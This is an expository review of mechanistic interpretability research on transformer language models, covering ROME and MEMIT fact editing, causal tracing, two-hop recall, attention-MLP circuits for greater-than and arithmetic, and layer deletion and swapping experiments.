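If MLPs at the subject's last token hold a fact, changing their weights should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with a method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats the second weight matrix of one MLP, which turns neuron activations into a write, as a lookup table. The activations that a subject's name produces are the key $k$, and the write $Wk$ is the value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME proceeds as follows:

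1. It records the activations at the last token of "Space Needle" after many random openings and averages them. This gives the key $k_*$.
2. It searches for a value $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP wrote it. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" close to what they were.
3. It changes the matrix so that the key produces the new value:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

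The matrix $C$ describes which keys are common in ordinary text, and using it makes the change affect those keys less. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$.

Meng and colleagues made 7,500 such changes to GPT-2 XL, each time starting from the original model. The edited model preferred the new answer in 100% of cases, after rounding, and in 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For related subjects whose facts should not have changed, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best at the last subject token around layer 18, within the range that tracing had identified, and the researchers took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

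ROME changes one fact in one layer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which changes thousands of facts and spreads each change over several layers. In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8, because tracing suggested that the MLPs throughout that range take part in recall. It first computes what the residual stream should contain after layer 8. It then changes the MLP in layer 3 to supply a sixth of the needed change, recomputes the states, changes the MLP in layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and continues up to layer 8, which supplies the rest.

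After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 85.8 out of 100 on a combined measure of success, generalisation and specificity, and ROME scored 50.3. ROME made its changes one after another, each possibly damaging the last, while MEMIT computed them as a batch, so the gap alone does not show that facts naturally occupy several layers. The team also had a practical reason for spreading the changes, which was that smaller changes to the weights make an edit more robust. ROME worked well with up to ten edits, and with few edits it generalised better to rephrased prompts than MEMIT did. MEMIT's results show that six layers can hold a fact in parallel, but not whether training stores facts that way.

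### Why tracing does not predict where to edit

Meng and colleagues found that, averaged over many facts, the layers with the largest tracing effects were roughly the layers where edits worked best. Hase and colleagues compared tracing effects and edit success fact by fact, tracing 652 facts that GPT-J knew and applying ROME at nine layers. Tracing placed many of these facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If edits had to target the layer where a fact is stored, facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit there than facts with a weak one.

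At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing may have had little left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including MEMIT and fine-tuning, and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the edited layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average. That left much for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing did best when the edit had to bring out the right answer despite a noisy subject, as in causal tracing itself. The result also held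 for facts with traces concentrated in a few layers.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override what other layers have built up, which would explain these results. Suppose that the MLPs in layers 5 to 9 each add 1 to the score of "Seattle". If an edit at layer 15 adds 8 to the score of "Paris", the model will answer "Paris" even though all five original contributions are still there. ROME's second step finds such an edit by searching for a value that produces the new answer with the rest of the model in place. The edited layer only has to run before later attention heads read the subject's position. That would explain why ROME works at such a wide range of depths and why it fails at the last layer, which has no attention heads after it.

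On this account, tracing and editing test different things, so neither is refuted if one doesn't predict the other. But it also means that ROME's success at layer 18 doesn't support tracing, though it seemed to.

Hase and colleagues find their own explanation somewhat surprising, since later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones, so it should matter where a piece of information enters. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) argue instead, in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, that recall requires several transformations of the subject's representation, and that an edit succeeds when it intervenes at one of the necessary stages, wherever the fact is stored. This may well be true of edits in early layers, but overriding more easily explains ROME's success at layer 25 of GPT-J's 28, which is later than most of the places where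 tracing finds facts.

### Building up the subject and extracting the answer

Causal tracing shows which states carry useful information, but not when that information moves. To find out when, Geva and colleagues used *attention knockout*. They set the attention score between two positions to minus infinity, which made the attention weight zero, so the later position could read nothing from the earlier one. Because the information might already have crossed in a lower layer, they blocked several layers at once. This lets less information through but, as with causal tracing, makes it harder to tell which layer is responsible.

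Blocking attention from the last position to the subject caused a large drop in the probability of the answer. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt cut the probability by 35 to 45%, and the critical layers were earlier than those for the subject.

Early MLPs play a large part in building up the subject's representation. When Geva and colleagues zeroed ten consecutive early MLPs at the subject's last token in GPT-2, the share of top-scoring words at layer 40 that were related to the subject fell by about 88%. Zeroing attention sublayers instead reduced it by less than 30%.

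The researchers then looked for extraction, meaning an attention or MLP update at the last position that scores the model's eventual answer above every other word. Attention produced such an update in 68.2% of the prompts and MLPs in 31.3%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation before attention moved it to the top, so the heads do more than copy the subject's top word. Extraction also depends on the earlier stage, since its rate fell by up to half when the researchers gave the upper attention sublayers an early version of the subject's representation.

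Some attention heads seem to store part of the fact themselves. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% of those in GPT-J, the matrix $W_{OV}$ of some head linked a token of the subject directly to the answer. In GPT-2 these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the model. The figures are approximate because they come from applying each matrix to plain token vectors, which differ from the inputs to a head in layer 30. Still, they suggest that attention does more than move facts stored in MLPs. If an early MLP and a late head both connect the Eiffel Tower with Paris, the fact is stored in two places, and their contributions may add up, as in the sums that Chughtai and colleagues found.

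### A lookup that resists explanation

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain the early stage neuron by neuron. They chose a narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays, and isolated the part of a pretrained model that does it. Five early MLP layers do the lookup. Given the sum of the tokens in an athlete's name, these layers produce a vector from which the sport is easy to read, and the result is correct for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set.

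The team therefore knew what this small network computed and could inspect every weight in it. They still describe their attempt to reverse-engineer it as mostly a failure. They ruled out some simple hypotheses about how the lookup works but did not find a full explanation.

The task itself may be part of the reason. In its ideal form, recalling facts is pure memorisation, because no general rule leads from "Michael Jordan" to basketball. A network that adds numbers has to compute something like a carried digit, which researchers can look for. A lookup table needs no such intermediate result, so the state after the third of five layers may have no clear meaning. Without knowing how the neurons work, it is also hard to tell whether the five layers work in sequence or each add a share of the answer.

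In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) build an MLP to store a chosen set of facts, rather than searching a trained one for facts. This shows that an MLP can be designed to serve as a lookup table. If trained models spread a lookup over several layers, the reason need not be that an MLP is unsuited to the task.

### Which layers a recall needs

Hochman and colleagues measured how many layers take part in recalling a fact, using 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). One prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and the correct answer is "German". To find the layer by which the model has finished processing the subject, they first froze the vectors for "Angela Merkel" after a given layer and used them in all higher layers. On average, the models could still answer correctly when the subject's vectors were frozen at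 about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen.

Next they tested which of the layers up to that point were necessary. They passed Merkel's vectors through only a chosen set of layers, feeding the output of each directly into the next chosen layer. In the skipped layers, they put states from a run on the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers were unnecessary. They found a short path for each fact with a greedy search that skipped as many layers as possible at each step.

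The paths contained about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. In Qwen, 78.6% of them skipped at least one layer. Only 33.1% did in Llama, so a typical recall used an unbroken run of the first few layers. The term "non-contiguous" in the paper's title therefore describes Qwen much better than Llama.

The researchers conclude that models store each fact across several layers. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because a layer can be necessary without storing any of the fact. As they acknowledge, it may retrieve part of the answer, prepare the subject for retrieval, or convert the result into a form that later layers can use. Early layers have to combine "Angela" and "Merkel" into one person wherever the fact is stored. In a path of five layers, a single layer could therefore recall the fact while the others prepare its input and use its output.

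They also found that the finished vector is often not enough. When they supplied it to all later layers but replaced all earlier states with those from the Gates prompt, Llama failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. Later positions had evidently also read the subject at intermediate stages. The account in which MLPs first complete the subject and attention then reads it therefore oversimplifies how the models recall many facts.

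Without the limit on how late a path may end, the same search found a second path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended much later, on average around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. This is strong evidence that deeper layers can produce most of these answers, but it doesn't establish whether they do so in an undisturbed run. Hochman and colleagues leave open the possibility that the second paths are leftovers from training. Where the paths end also depends on the method. When the team replaced the conflicting Gates states with frozen Merkel states, the second paths in Llama ended around layer 18 instead of 14, although the number of layers in them barely changed.

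### Two-hop questions

Questions that require two recalls are a natural test of the deeper layers. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that Yoko Ono was his spouse. As with Alan Turing's birthplace, the second recall has to happen in a later layer than the first, unless the model has memorised the combination.

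Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, collected 82,020 such questions and tested them on six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They removed questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, for example if it completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". To see when each person appeared, they copied internal states into a different prompt that leads the model to describe what the copied state represents. They counted a state as encoding John Lennon if the model described him.

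When the models answered correctly, the intermediate person (Lennon in this example) was readable at the end of the first hop (the word "Imagine") in 46 to 75% of cases. In the five smaller models, which have 32 to 40 layers, the intermediate person first appeared between layers 5 and 9 on average, and the final answer appeared at the last token between layers 13 and 17. Two serial recalls would produce this order, but the method found no intermediate person in many correct cases, so the models may have reached some answers in other ways.

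A model sometimes gets a question wrong although it knows both of the required facts separately. Biran and colleagues suspected that in these cases the model finishes recalling the first fact too late, after the layers that could recall the second have already run. Their direct evidence for a delay is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate person appeared at layer 11.9 on average in failed questions and at layer 8.9 in successful ones. Four of the six models showed a delay, but in the other two the person appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

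They therefore tested the idea by *back-patching*. They ran the question once, took the state at one position in a later layer, and ran the question again with that state inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. Suppose Lennon first appears at layer 12. Inserting that state at layer 5 lets layers 5 to 12 process "John Lennon", which they could not do in the first run. For up to 66% of the questions the model had failed, back-patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

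This figure counts a question as solved if any pair of layers works. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs, and the best pair is known only in hindsight, so 66% is an upper limit on what the technique could achieve in practice. The result also suggests that some facts are available only at certain depths. If layers 12 to 32 could recall Lennon's wife as well as layers 5 to 12 can, it should not be necessary to send Lennon back to an earlier layer.

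Another possible explanation is that back-patching gives the model more layers in total. If the second recall was unfinished at layer 32, it would also benefit from the extra steps, wherever the fact is stored. Running the upper layers twice would help separate the two explanations, because it adds depth without rerunning the early layers.

Two differences between the experiments may explain why the second paths that Hochman and colleagues found seem to contradict the idea that facts are confined to certain depths. Hochman and colleagues selected prompts that the models answer correctly, while Biran and colleagues selected questions that the models fail. A model might be able to recall most facts at several depths and fail on two-hop questions mainly when they need one of the other facts. Hochman and colleagues also fed the deeper layers the token vectors of a name, whereas in a two-hop question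 these layers receive a representation of a person whom the model has inferred and the prompt never names.

Pictures create a similar difficulty, because a model has to recognise what a photograph shows before it can recall anything about it. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) applied causal tracing to models that accept images. In three LLaVA-style models, which add image input to an existing language model, only the later site near the end of the prompt was active when the subject was a picture. The underlying language models used their early layers when the same kind of subject was given as text. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed both sites for pictures too, so image input does not by itself prevent a model from using its early MLPs.

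## Circuits in which attention feeds later MLPs

Studies of factual recall show that heads and MLPs work together, but they rarely show which head feeds which MLP. These connections are easier to find in tasks such as comparing years or adding numbers, because researchers know which earlier tokens the answer depends on and can change them one at a time. They usually look for a *circuit*, a small set of heads, MLPs and connections between them that does the task about as well as the whole model.

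### Path patching

Activation patching replaces a head's output for every later component. If the model's answer changes, the head may have acted through an MLP, through another head or directly on the final scores. *Path patching* tests a single connection by replacing the output for only one later component.

This is possible because every component reads a sum. Suppose $A$ is a head, $B$ is a later MLP, and $x$ is the vector that $B$ reads, before normalisation. Let $A(p)$ be the head's write on the original prompt and $A(p')$ its write on a second prompt. The researcher changes the input of $B$ to

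$$x - A(p) + A(p'),$$

while all other components still read $A(p)$. The changed output of $B$ then travels on to the final scores along whichever paths the researcher has chosen.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) sets out this procedure in a study of how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The paper distinguishes a component's direct effect on the output scores from its total effect, which also includes its effects through later components. One head in layer 24 had a large total effect, mostly because it supplied information to later heads.

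A strong connection from a head to an MLP is not enough to show gating, because path patching changes only the attention write, and an MLP that simply added its inputs would also respond to that change. To compute a double difference, the researcher must also vary the MLP's other input.

### The greater-than circuit

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used path patching on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A typical prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. They measured performance as the total probability of the years after 32 minus that of the other years. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on this measure.

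Each prompt had a counterpart with a start year ending in 01. Working backwards from the final scores, the analysis found that the last four MLPs (8 to 11) and one head in layer 9 had the largest direct effects. These MLPs act at the end of the prompt, and only attention can have brought the start year there. MLP 11 depended mostly on the three MLPs before it. MLP 9 depended on the layer-9 head, and MLP 8 on six heads in layers 5 to 8.

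At the last position, the heads attend to the start year, and their writes raise the score of that same year. The heads therefore deliver "32" without comparing it with anything. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of the years after 32, and MLP 11 mainly raises those of the first 50 years or so. The write of MLP 8 shows no such pattern, because MLP 8 acts mostly through the MLPs after it. Hanna and colleagues confirmed this by patching its direct and indirect paths separately:

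| Component | Drop from patching its direct path | Drop from patching its paths through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

An MLP that receives "01" stops helping and also raises the scores of wrong years such as 1715, so patching does more damage than deletion would. The drops therefore don't measure how much of the computation each MLP does.

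To test the whole circuit, the researchers gave the original prompt only to the circuit's connections and the "01" prompt to the rest of the model. Performance was 72.7%, close to nine tenths of the original. Swapping the two prompts gave −36.6%, so the model preferred wrong years.

The circuit is distributed both in parallel and in series. MLPs 9 to 11 each add to the scores of years after the start year, and each also uses what earlier MLPs have written. The work is also spread across neurons within a layer. Patching most of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons has almost no effect, and none of the neurons that matter can compare years alone, because a neuron can only scale one fixed pattern of scores, while the right pattern changes with the start year. Together, the ten most important neurons roughly perform the comparison.

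These experiments do not test for gating, because the start year is the only input that Hanna and colleagues varied. The task doesn't obviously require an interaction either. If each start year had its own direction in the residual stream, a linear map could turn it into higher scores for all later years. Performance fell only to 64.7% when the researchers erased the linearly readable information about the year from head outputs, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But the year may also have reached the MLPs by other routes, and the researchers do not claim to know how the MLPs make the comparison.

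Context also affects whether GPT-2 small uses the circuit on other prompts, though not always appropriately. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model should predict an earlier year, but it uses the same circuit and predicts a later one. The circuit would give a suitable answer for "1732 is smaller than 17", but the model relies on other heads and MLPs and repeats "32". Something in the wording determines which mechanism the model uses, perhaps by switching neurons in the late MLPs on or off or by changing the heads' outputs.

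### Arithmetic at the last position

Addition problems allow a better test because a researcher can vary the two numbers separately. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) patched whole attention and MLP sublayers in GPT-J on questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?" The sublayers that mattered were the first MLP at the number tokens and, at the last position, the attention sublayers in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layers 19 and 20.

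Two questions with different numbers usually have different results too, so a large effect could mean that a sublayer carries the numbers or the result. The researchers therefore also patched between questions with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. MLPs in the upper half of the model at the last position then accounted for only 4.4% of the effect of all MLPs, down from 40.2%, as calculated on a logarithmic scale. The most influential attention layers hardly changed. Attention therefore seems to carry the numbers, while the late MLPs write something that depends on the result. Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B showed the same contrast.

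For addition, even this does not establish an interaction, because the residual stream would add the two numbers without an MLP if both arrived as lengths along the same direction.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined neurons, mainly in the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, using prompts of the form "226 - 68 =". Three attention heads were important for all four arithmetic operations. Counting layers from 0, a head in layer 2 copies the operator to the last position, one in layer 15 copies the second number, and one in layer 16 copies the first. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. With the other heads fixed at their average outputs, the model kept about 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the right answer.

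Within each MLP from layer 16 upwards, about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, were enough for the arithmetic. The researchers recorded how strongly each one fired for every pair of numbers. Many fired in simple patterns, which they call heuristics. For example, one neuron in layer 24 fires for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its output raises the scores of numbers in that range.

These recordings contain what the double difference needs. Treat the layer-24 neuron as either fully on (1) or off (0):

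| First number | Second number 68 | Second number 108 |
|---|---|---|
| 226 | 1 (result 158) | 0 (result 118) |
| 266 | 0 (result 198) | 1 (result 158) |

Raising the first number from 226 to 266 switches the neuron off if the second number is 68 and on if it is 108. The double difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, so the two numbers interact. Other neurons respond to only one of the numbers, for example by activating when it is even, so their double difference is zero.

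This is better evidence of gating than anything in the greater-than study, with two qualifications. First, attention delivers both numbers, so neither is more naturally the switch. Second, the numbers do interact, but earlier MLPs may have combined them several layers before layer 24, in which case the neuron only reads the result.

The operator is a more natural candidate for a switch, since there are only four operators and hundreds of numbers. Nikankin and colleagues found that different operators rely on partly different neurons. On average across pairs of operators, 54% of the neurons important for either operator were important for both. This doesn't show that the operator gates neurons, because importance measures a neuron's effect on the answer, and a neuron could fire identically for 226 + 68 and 226 − 68 while helping with only one of them. Testing for gating would require comparing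 the neurons' activations across operators with the numbers held fixed.

The evidence for parallel distribution is stronger. Each prompt matches several heuristics, and each heuristic adds a little to the score of the right answer. Switching off all neurons of one heuristic reduced accuracy on the prompts it applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Errors also seem to occur when the heuristics' combined support for the right answer is too weak. Prompts the model got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average than prompts it got right, but these neurons together gave the right answer slightly less support.

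### When the numbers arrive

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested how late the numbers in an arithmetic problem can reach the last position. They gave Llama 3 8B problems with three numbers and, at each position, replaced the state after the first 15 layers with an average over many problems that had the same token there but random numbers elsewhere. This form of mean ablation removes only the information about the other numbers. The model still added three numbers almost as well as before, but it failed when they extended the replacement to a sixteenth layer.

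They then restricted attention in the remaining layers so that only the last position could read the others, and only in layers 15 and 16. Every position could still attend to the special token that opens the text. This stripped-down model solved 99.5% of the three-number additions that the full model got right. In the full model, preventing the last position from reading the others in layer 15 alone greatly reduced performance on every task.

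Five of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 were enough to keep 95.5% accuracy on addition. They included the two number-copying heads that Nikankin and colleagues had found. With three numbers, the layer-16 head reads the first number, and two layer-15 heads read the second and third. The layer-16 MLP is therefore the first that can combine all three. For problems with two numbers, Nikankin and colleagues also found that layer 16 was the first layer where a trained probe could extract the answer. Mamidanna and colleagues used the cruder logit lens and found the answer only around layer 24.

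The model evidently does not need to add the first two numbers at an earlier position and pass on their sum. In two-hop factual questions, by contrast, the intermediate person was often readable before the end of the prompt. The model may still add the numbers in several steps at the last position, since 15 layers remain after layer 16.

Mamidanna and colleagues kept the operator fixed and varied only the numbers, so their averages preserved the operator. Their result is therefore compatible with the layer-2 head that copies the operator. If that head does the same in these problems, the operator arrives 13 layers before the numbers. One would expect this order if the operator selects what the MLPs do with the numbers, but neither study tested whether it does.

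The transfer of numbers is less abrupt in the earlier models Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, so the sharp transfer in Llama is not a general property of transformers. Pythia-6.9B needed seven layers of transfer and GPT-J needed eight, both starting at layer 9. Even with these layers, their stripped-down versions solved only 62% and 65%, respectively, of the two-number additions that the full models got right.

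### Scoring the heads that feed a neuron

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, started from individual neurons and looked for the attention heads that activate them. They chose next-token neurons. Each has a write direction that closely matches one token, so it raises that token's score when it fires. They took 40 of these neurons from each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large. For each neuron, they kept the 20 prompts, out of 10,000, on which it fired most strongly.

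If $o$ is the write of a head and $r_u$ the direction that neuron $u$ reads, the head's attribution score is

$$r_u \cdot o.$$

Ignoring normalisation, this score is what the head adds to the neuron's pre-activation. The researchers counted a head as active on a prompt if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average.

Some heads were active for only some of a neuron's prompts. For the neuron that predicts "as", one head was active in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as" but not in "such as" or "so long as". For the "number" neuron, one head was active for rankings, as in "peaked at number one", and another for identification, as in "passport number".

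Such clear cases are not typical. The researchers had GPT-4 describe when each head was active and then use the description to classify new prompts. In GPT-2 Large the average score was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Some of the failures occurred because GPT-4 did not recognise heads that respond to repeated phrases.

Neo and colleagues tested whether the heads mattered by setting each head's output to zero, one at a time. The probability of the neuron's token fell more on prompts where the head had been active. This difference was highly statistically significant in three sizes of GPT-2, but the effect was small. To explain the small effect, they suggest that similar heads may be active in the same contexts, which would be a parallel sum, or that backup heads take over, which would be redundancy. Much of the effect may also have bypassed the neuron, since zeroing a head changes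 the input of every later component. Path patching from the head to the neuron would exclude these other paths.

The attribution score cannot show gating because it is one term in a sum. The prompts are also a problem because the neuron fires strongly on all of them. On "such as", the neuron fires without the head that activates it on "as early as", so it doesn't always need that head to fire. The examples instead suggest that different heads can activate the same neuron in different contexts. The experiments did not measure the double difference, which a test for gating would require.

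### A neuron that switches later neurons

Like attention, an MLP neuron can gate later computation. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied an MLP neuron that is active on German text. They found late-layer neurons that recognise short token sequences common in German and raise the scores of likely continuations. These neurons activate only if the German neuron is active.

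As described, the later neuron activates only when the sequence appears in German text. This is both gating, in the sense of the double difference, and serial distribution.

Attention still has to bring in the rest of the sequence and the evidence that the text is German, but an MLP's output determines whether the later neuron fires. An experimenter who tests only attention outputs could therefore miss this gate, or mistake a head that feeds the German neuron for the gate.

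Quirke and colleagues found that the German neuron and the sequence-recognising neurons had independent functions early in training. The circuit that detects German formed partly because it helped predict which single tokens are frequent in German. The combined circuit then formed gradually, not in the sudden jump that earlier work had proposed. A component can thus both add to the prediction directly and control other components.

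### Composition-oriented heads in newer models

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined attention heads throughout five newer models instead of searching for one circuit. The models were three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

The researchers recorded the size of each head's output at every token a model generated while answering ten school-level maths questions. For each pair of heads, they estimated how well the two sizes at one token predict the two sizes at the next. A pair scores high on *composition* if it carries information that is available only from both heads together, both at the current token and at the next. It scores high on *preservation* if each head alone carries the same information at both tokens. A head's final score is its average composition minus its average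 preservation.

Composition-oriented heads were concentrated away from the first and last layers, but their distribution varied by model. They clustered in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, in earlier layers of Qwen3-4B, and across a broader range of layers in Qwen3-14B. In Llama 3.1, composition- and preservation-oriented heads alternated across the intermediate layers, and the pattern in Gemma was noisier. Gemma's accuracy fell most when the researchers removed the most composition-oriented heads first, least when they removed the most preservation-oriented heads first, and by an intermediate amount when they removed heads at random.

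The ablation shows that the score picks out heads that matter, but not that these heads feed or gate MLPs. Two writes of the same size can differ in content and push a neuron in opposite directions. Composition here is also only a statistical relation between heads over successive tokens. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that working with pairs of heads may miss interactions between attention and MLPs.

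One of their other experiments does test connections between layers, by subtracting one layer's write from the input of a single later layer and recomputing only that later layer. This resembles path patching, but each end of the path is a whole layer and nothing replaces the removed write. Later layers changed most when the removed write came from a middle layer. Because a layer's write combines attention and MLP outputs, the experiment can't distinguish a head that feeds an MLP from an MLP that feeds a head.

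### Narrow prompts, small models and whole MLPs

A circuit that explains one kind of prompt may fail on another that seems to need the same function. The stripped-down Llama 3 8B matched the full model's accuracy on prompts such as "The sum of 12 and 30 is". On word problems about cookies and on short Python programs, it solved at most 2% of the additions and subtractions that the full model got right. The full model solved more than 99% of these problems, so it must use connections that the plain sums do not need.

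Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J represent each number in these prompts as a single token, while Qwen and Gemma split numbers into digits. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that split numbers may work differently, since the methods people use for written arithmetic depend on separate digits.

The greater-than circuit is the most fully mapped of these examples, but it comes from a 12-layer model, so it doesn't show whether an 80-layer model would use four MLPs or twenty for the same comparison. Some functions are also missing from small models. On a standard test with four options per question, Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family did so 26% of the time, close to chance. The smaller model did somewhat better when Lieberum and colleagues scored it on the text of the answers instead of the letters, which suggests that part of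 its difficulty was matching answers to letters.

Working with a large model limits how detailed the analysis can be. Lieberum and colleagues found 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, that together accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects on the correct letter. They examined several of the heads closely, but their explanation held only partly when they replaced the letters A to D with random ones. They treated each MLP at each position as a single unit because they had not investigated MLPs more deeply, and they recommend using neurons or groups of neurons in future work.

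Whether attention appears to gate an MLP can depend on whether the measurement covers the whole MLP or individual neurons. Attention might switch on some neurons that raise an answer's score and others that lower it. These effects could cancel, so the double difference of the whole MLP on that score could be close to zero even though attention gates many of its neurons.

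## Deleting, skipping and swapping layers

Circuit studies trace one function at a time, using prompts designed to elicit it. Deleting a whole layer is a much cruder method, but it works on any text, so it may reveal functions that nobody has thought to look for. The deletion usually harms the model's predictions surprisingly little, and researchers disagree about why.

### Networks as ensembles of short paths

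The idea comes from image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied networks whose layers add their output to a running sum, as transformer layers do. With input $y_0$ and two layers $f_1$ and $f_2$, the output is

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big).$$

The second layer receives both the original input and the first layer's output. Data can therefore pass through or skip each layer, which gives $2^n$ paths through $n$ layers. Deleting one layer removes half of these paths. Older networks without a running sum have only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

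The experiments supported this view. Deleting any layer of a 15-layer network of the older kind reduced it to guessing. Deleting one block from a 54-block residual network made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that shrink the image, where the effect was modest. The error rate rose smoothly as the researchers deleted or shuffled more blocks, just as an ensemble of voting models gets gradually worse when it loses members. Almost all the training signal travelled along paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. A network trained on these short paths alone did as well as the original, with an error rate of 5.96% against 6.10%.

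An ensemble in this sense is a case of parallel distribution, but the number of paths is a poor guide to how the work is divided. Because $f_2$ is nonlinear, its response to a sum of inputs is not the sum of its responses to each input, so the network's output is not literally the sum of $2^n$ separate contributions. Removing half of the paths also evidently did not remove half of the network's ability.

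### Removing and swapping layers in language models

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran similar experiments on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using a million tokens of varied text. They deleted a layer or swapped it with its neighbour, so that, for example, layer 13 ran before layer 12. Without retraining, the altered models generally kept 72 to 95% of the original models' top predictions.

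The damage was concentrated at the two ends of the network. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model and made its predictions very uncertain. Swapping the last two layers was about as bad in some models, though not in GPT-2. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the token vectors, because it converts them into the form that all later layers use. On this view, deleting it disrupts every later layer, so the size of the damage doesn't show which functions the first layer performs.

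In the middle layers, swapping neighbours did less harm than deleting layers. If layer 13 needed the result of layer 12, swapping them should do about as much harm as deleting one of them, but their order wouldn't matter if they contributed in parallel. Neighbouring middle layers therefore seem to depend little on each other. The swaps don't test whether layers further apart do, because a serial chain from layer 5 to layer 12 to layer 20 stays in order when any two neighbours are swapped.

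Swapping two layers also differs from copying one over the other (Garcia, 2026, *No Free Swap*). After a swap both layers still run, while after a copy one runs twice and the other doesn't run. Layers that make different contributions in parallel should tolerate a swap but not a copy, and layers that do the same job should tolerate both. In every pair Garcia tested, the swap changed the model's predictions no more than the copy did. In GPT-2 Medium, copying changed the predictions only slightly for 98 of the 276 pairs, and the most similar pairs were mainly in layers 4 to 8. In Qwen3-8B, removing layers chosen using the swap test did several times less damage than removing layers chosen using the copy test. In Llama 3.1 8B the two sets of choices did equally well, so a finding that layers are "interchangeable" depends on both the test and the model.

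Averages over varied text can hide a function that matters for only a few tokens. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports the effects of deleting single layers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, tested on writing short programs and solutions to maths problems. Some layers were dispensable, but deleting certain others sharply reduced the scores. The sensitive layers differed between models and between tasks.

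These drops might mean that some step of the task sits in one layer. They might also come from errors that accumulate over a long answer. If a deletion changes each token with a probability of 2%, a 100-token answer stays unchanged 13% of the time. At 5%, that falls to 0.6%. Most changes are harmless, but one wrong digit can ruin a calculation, so small differences between layers in the per-token error rate can produce large differences in how often the final answer is right.

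### Four stages of inference

From the pattern of damage and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed that language models work in four stages:

1. *Detokenisation.* Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention in these layers goes mostly to nearby tokens, and one head in Pythia 2.8B specialises in joining the pieces of a split word.
2. *Feature engineering.* The next layers build up meaning. A probe that tests whether "bank" has the same sense in two sentences does best on the middle layers, although the logit lens still finds no confident prediction there.
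3. *Prediction ensembling.* From about the middle of the model, neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become common, and the logit-lens prediction moves towards the final one.
4. *Residual sharpening.* In the last layers, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them, and the prediction becomes more certain.

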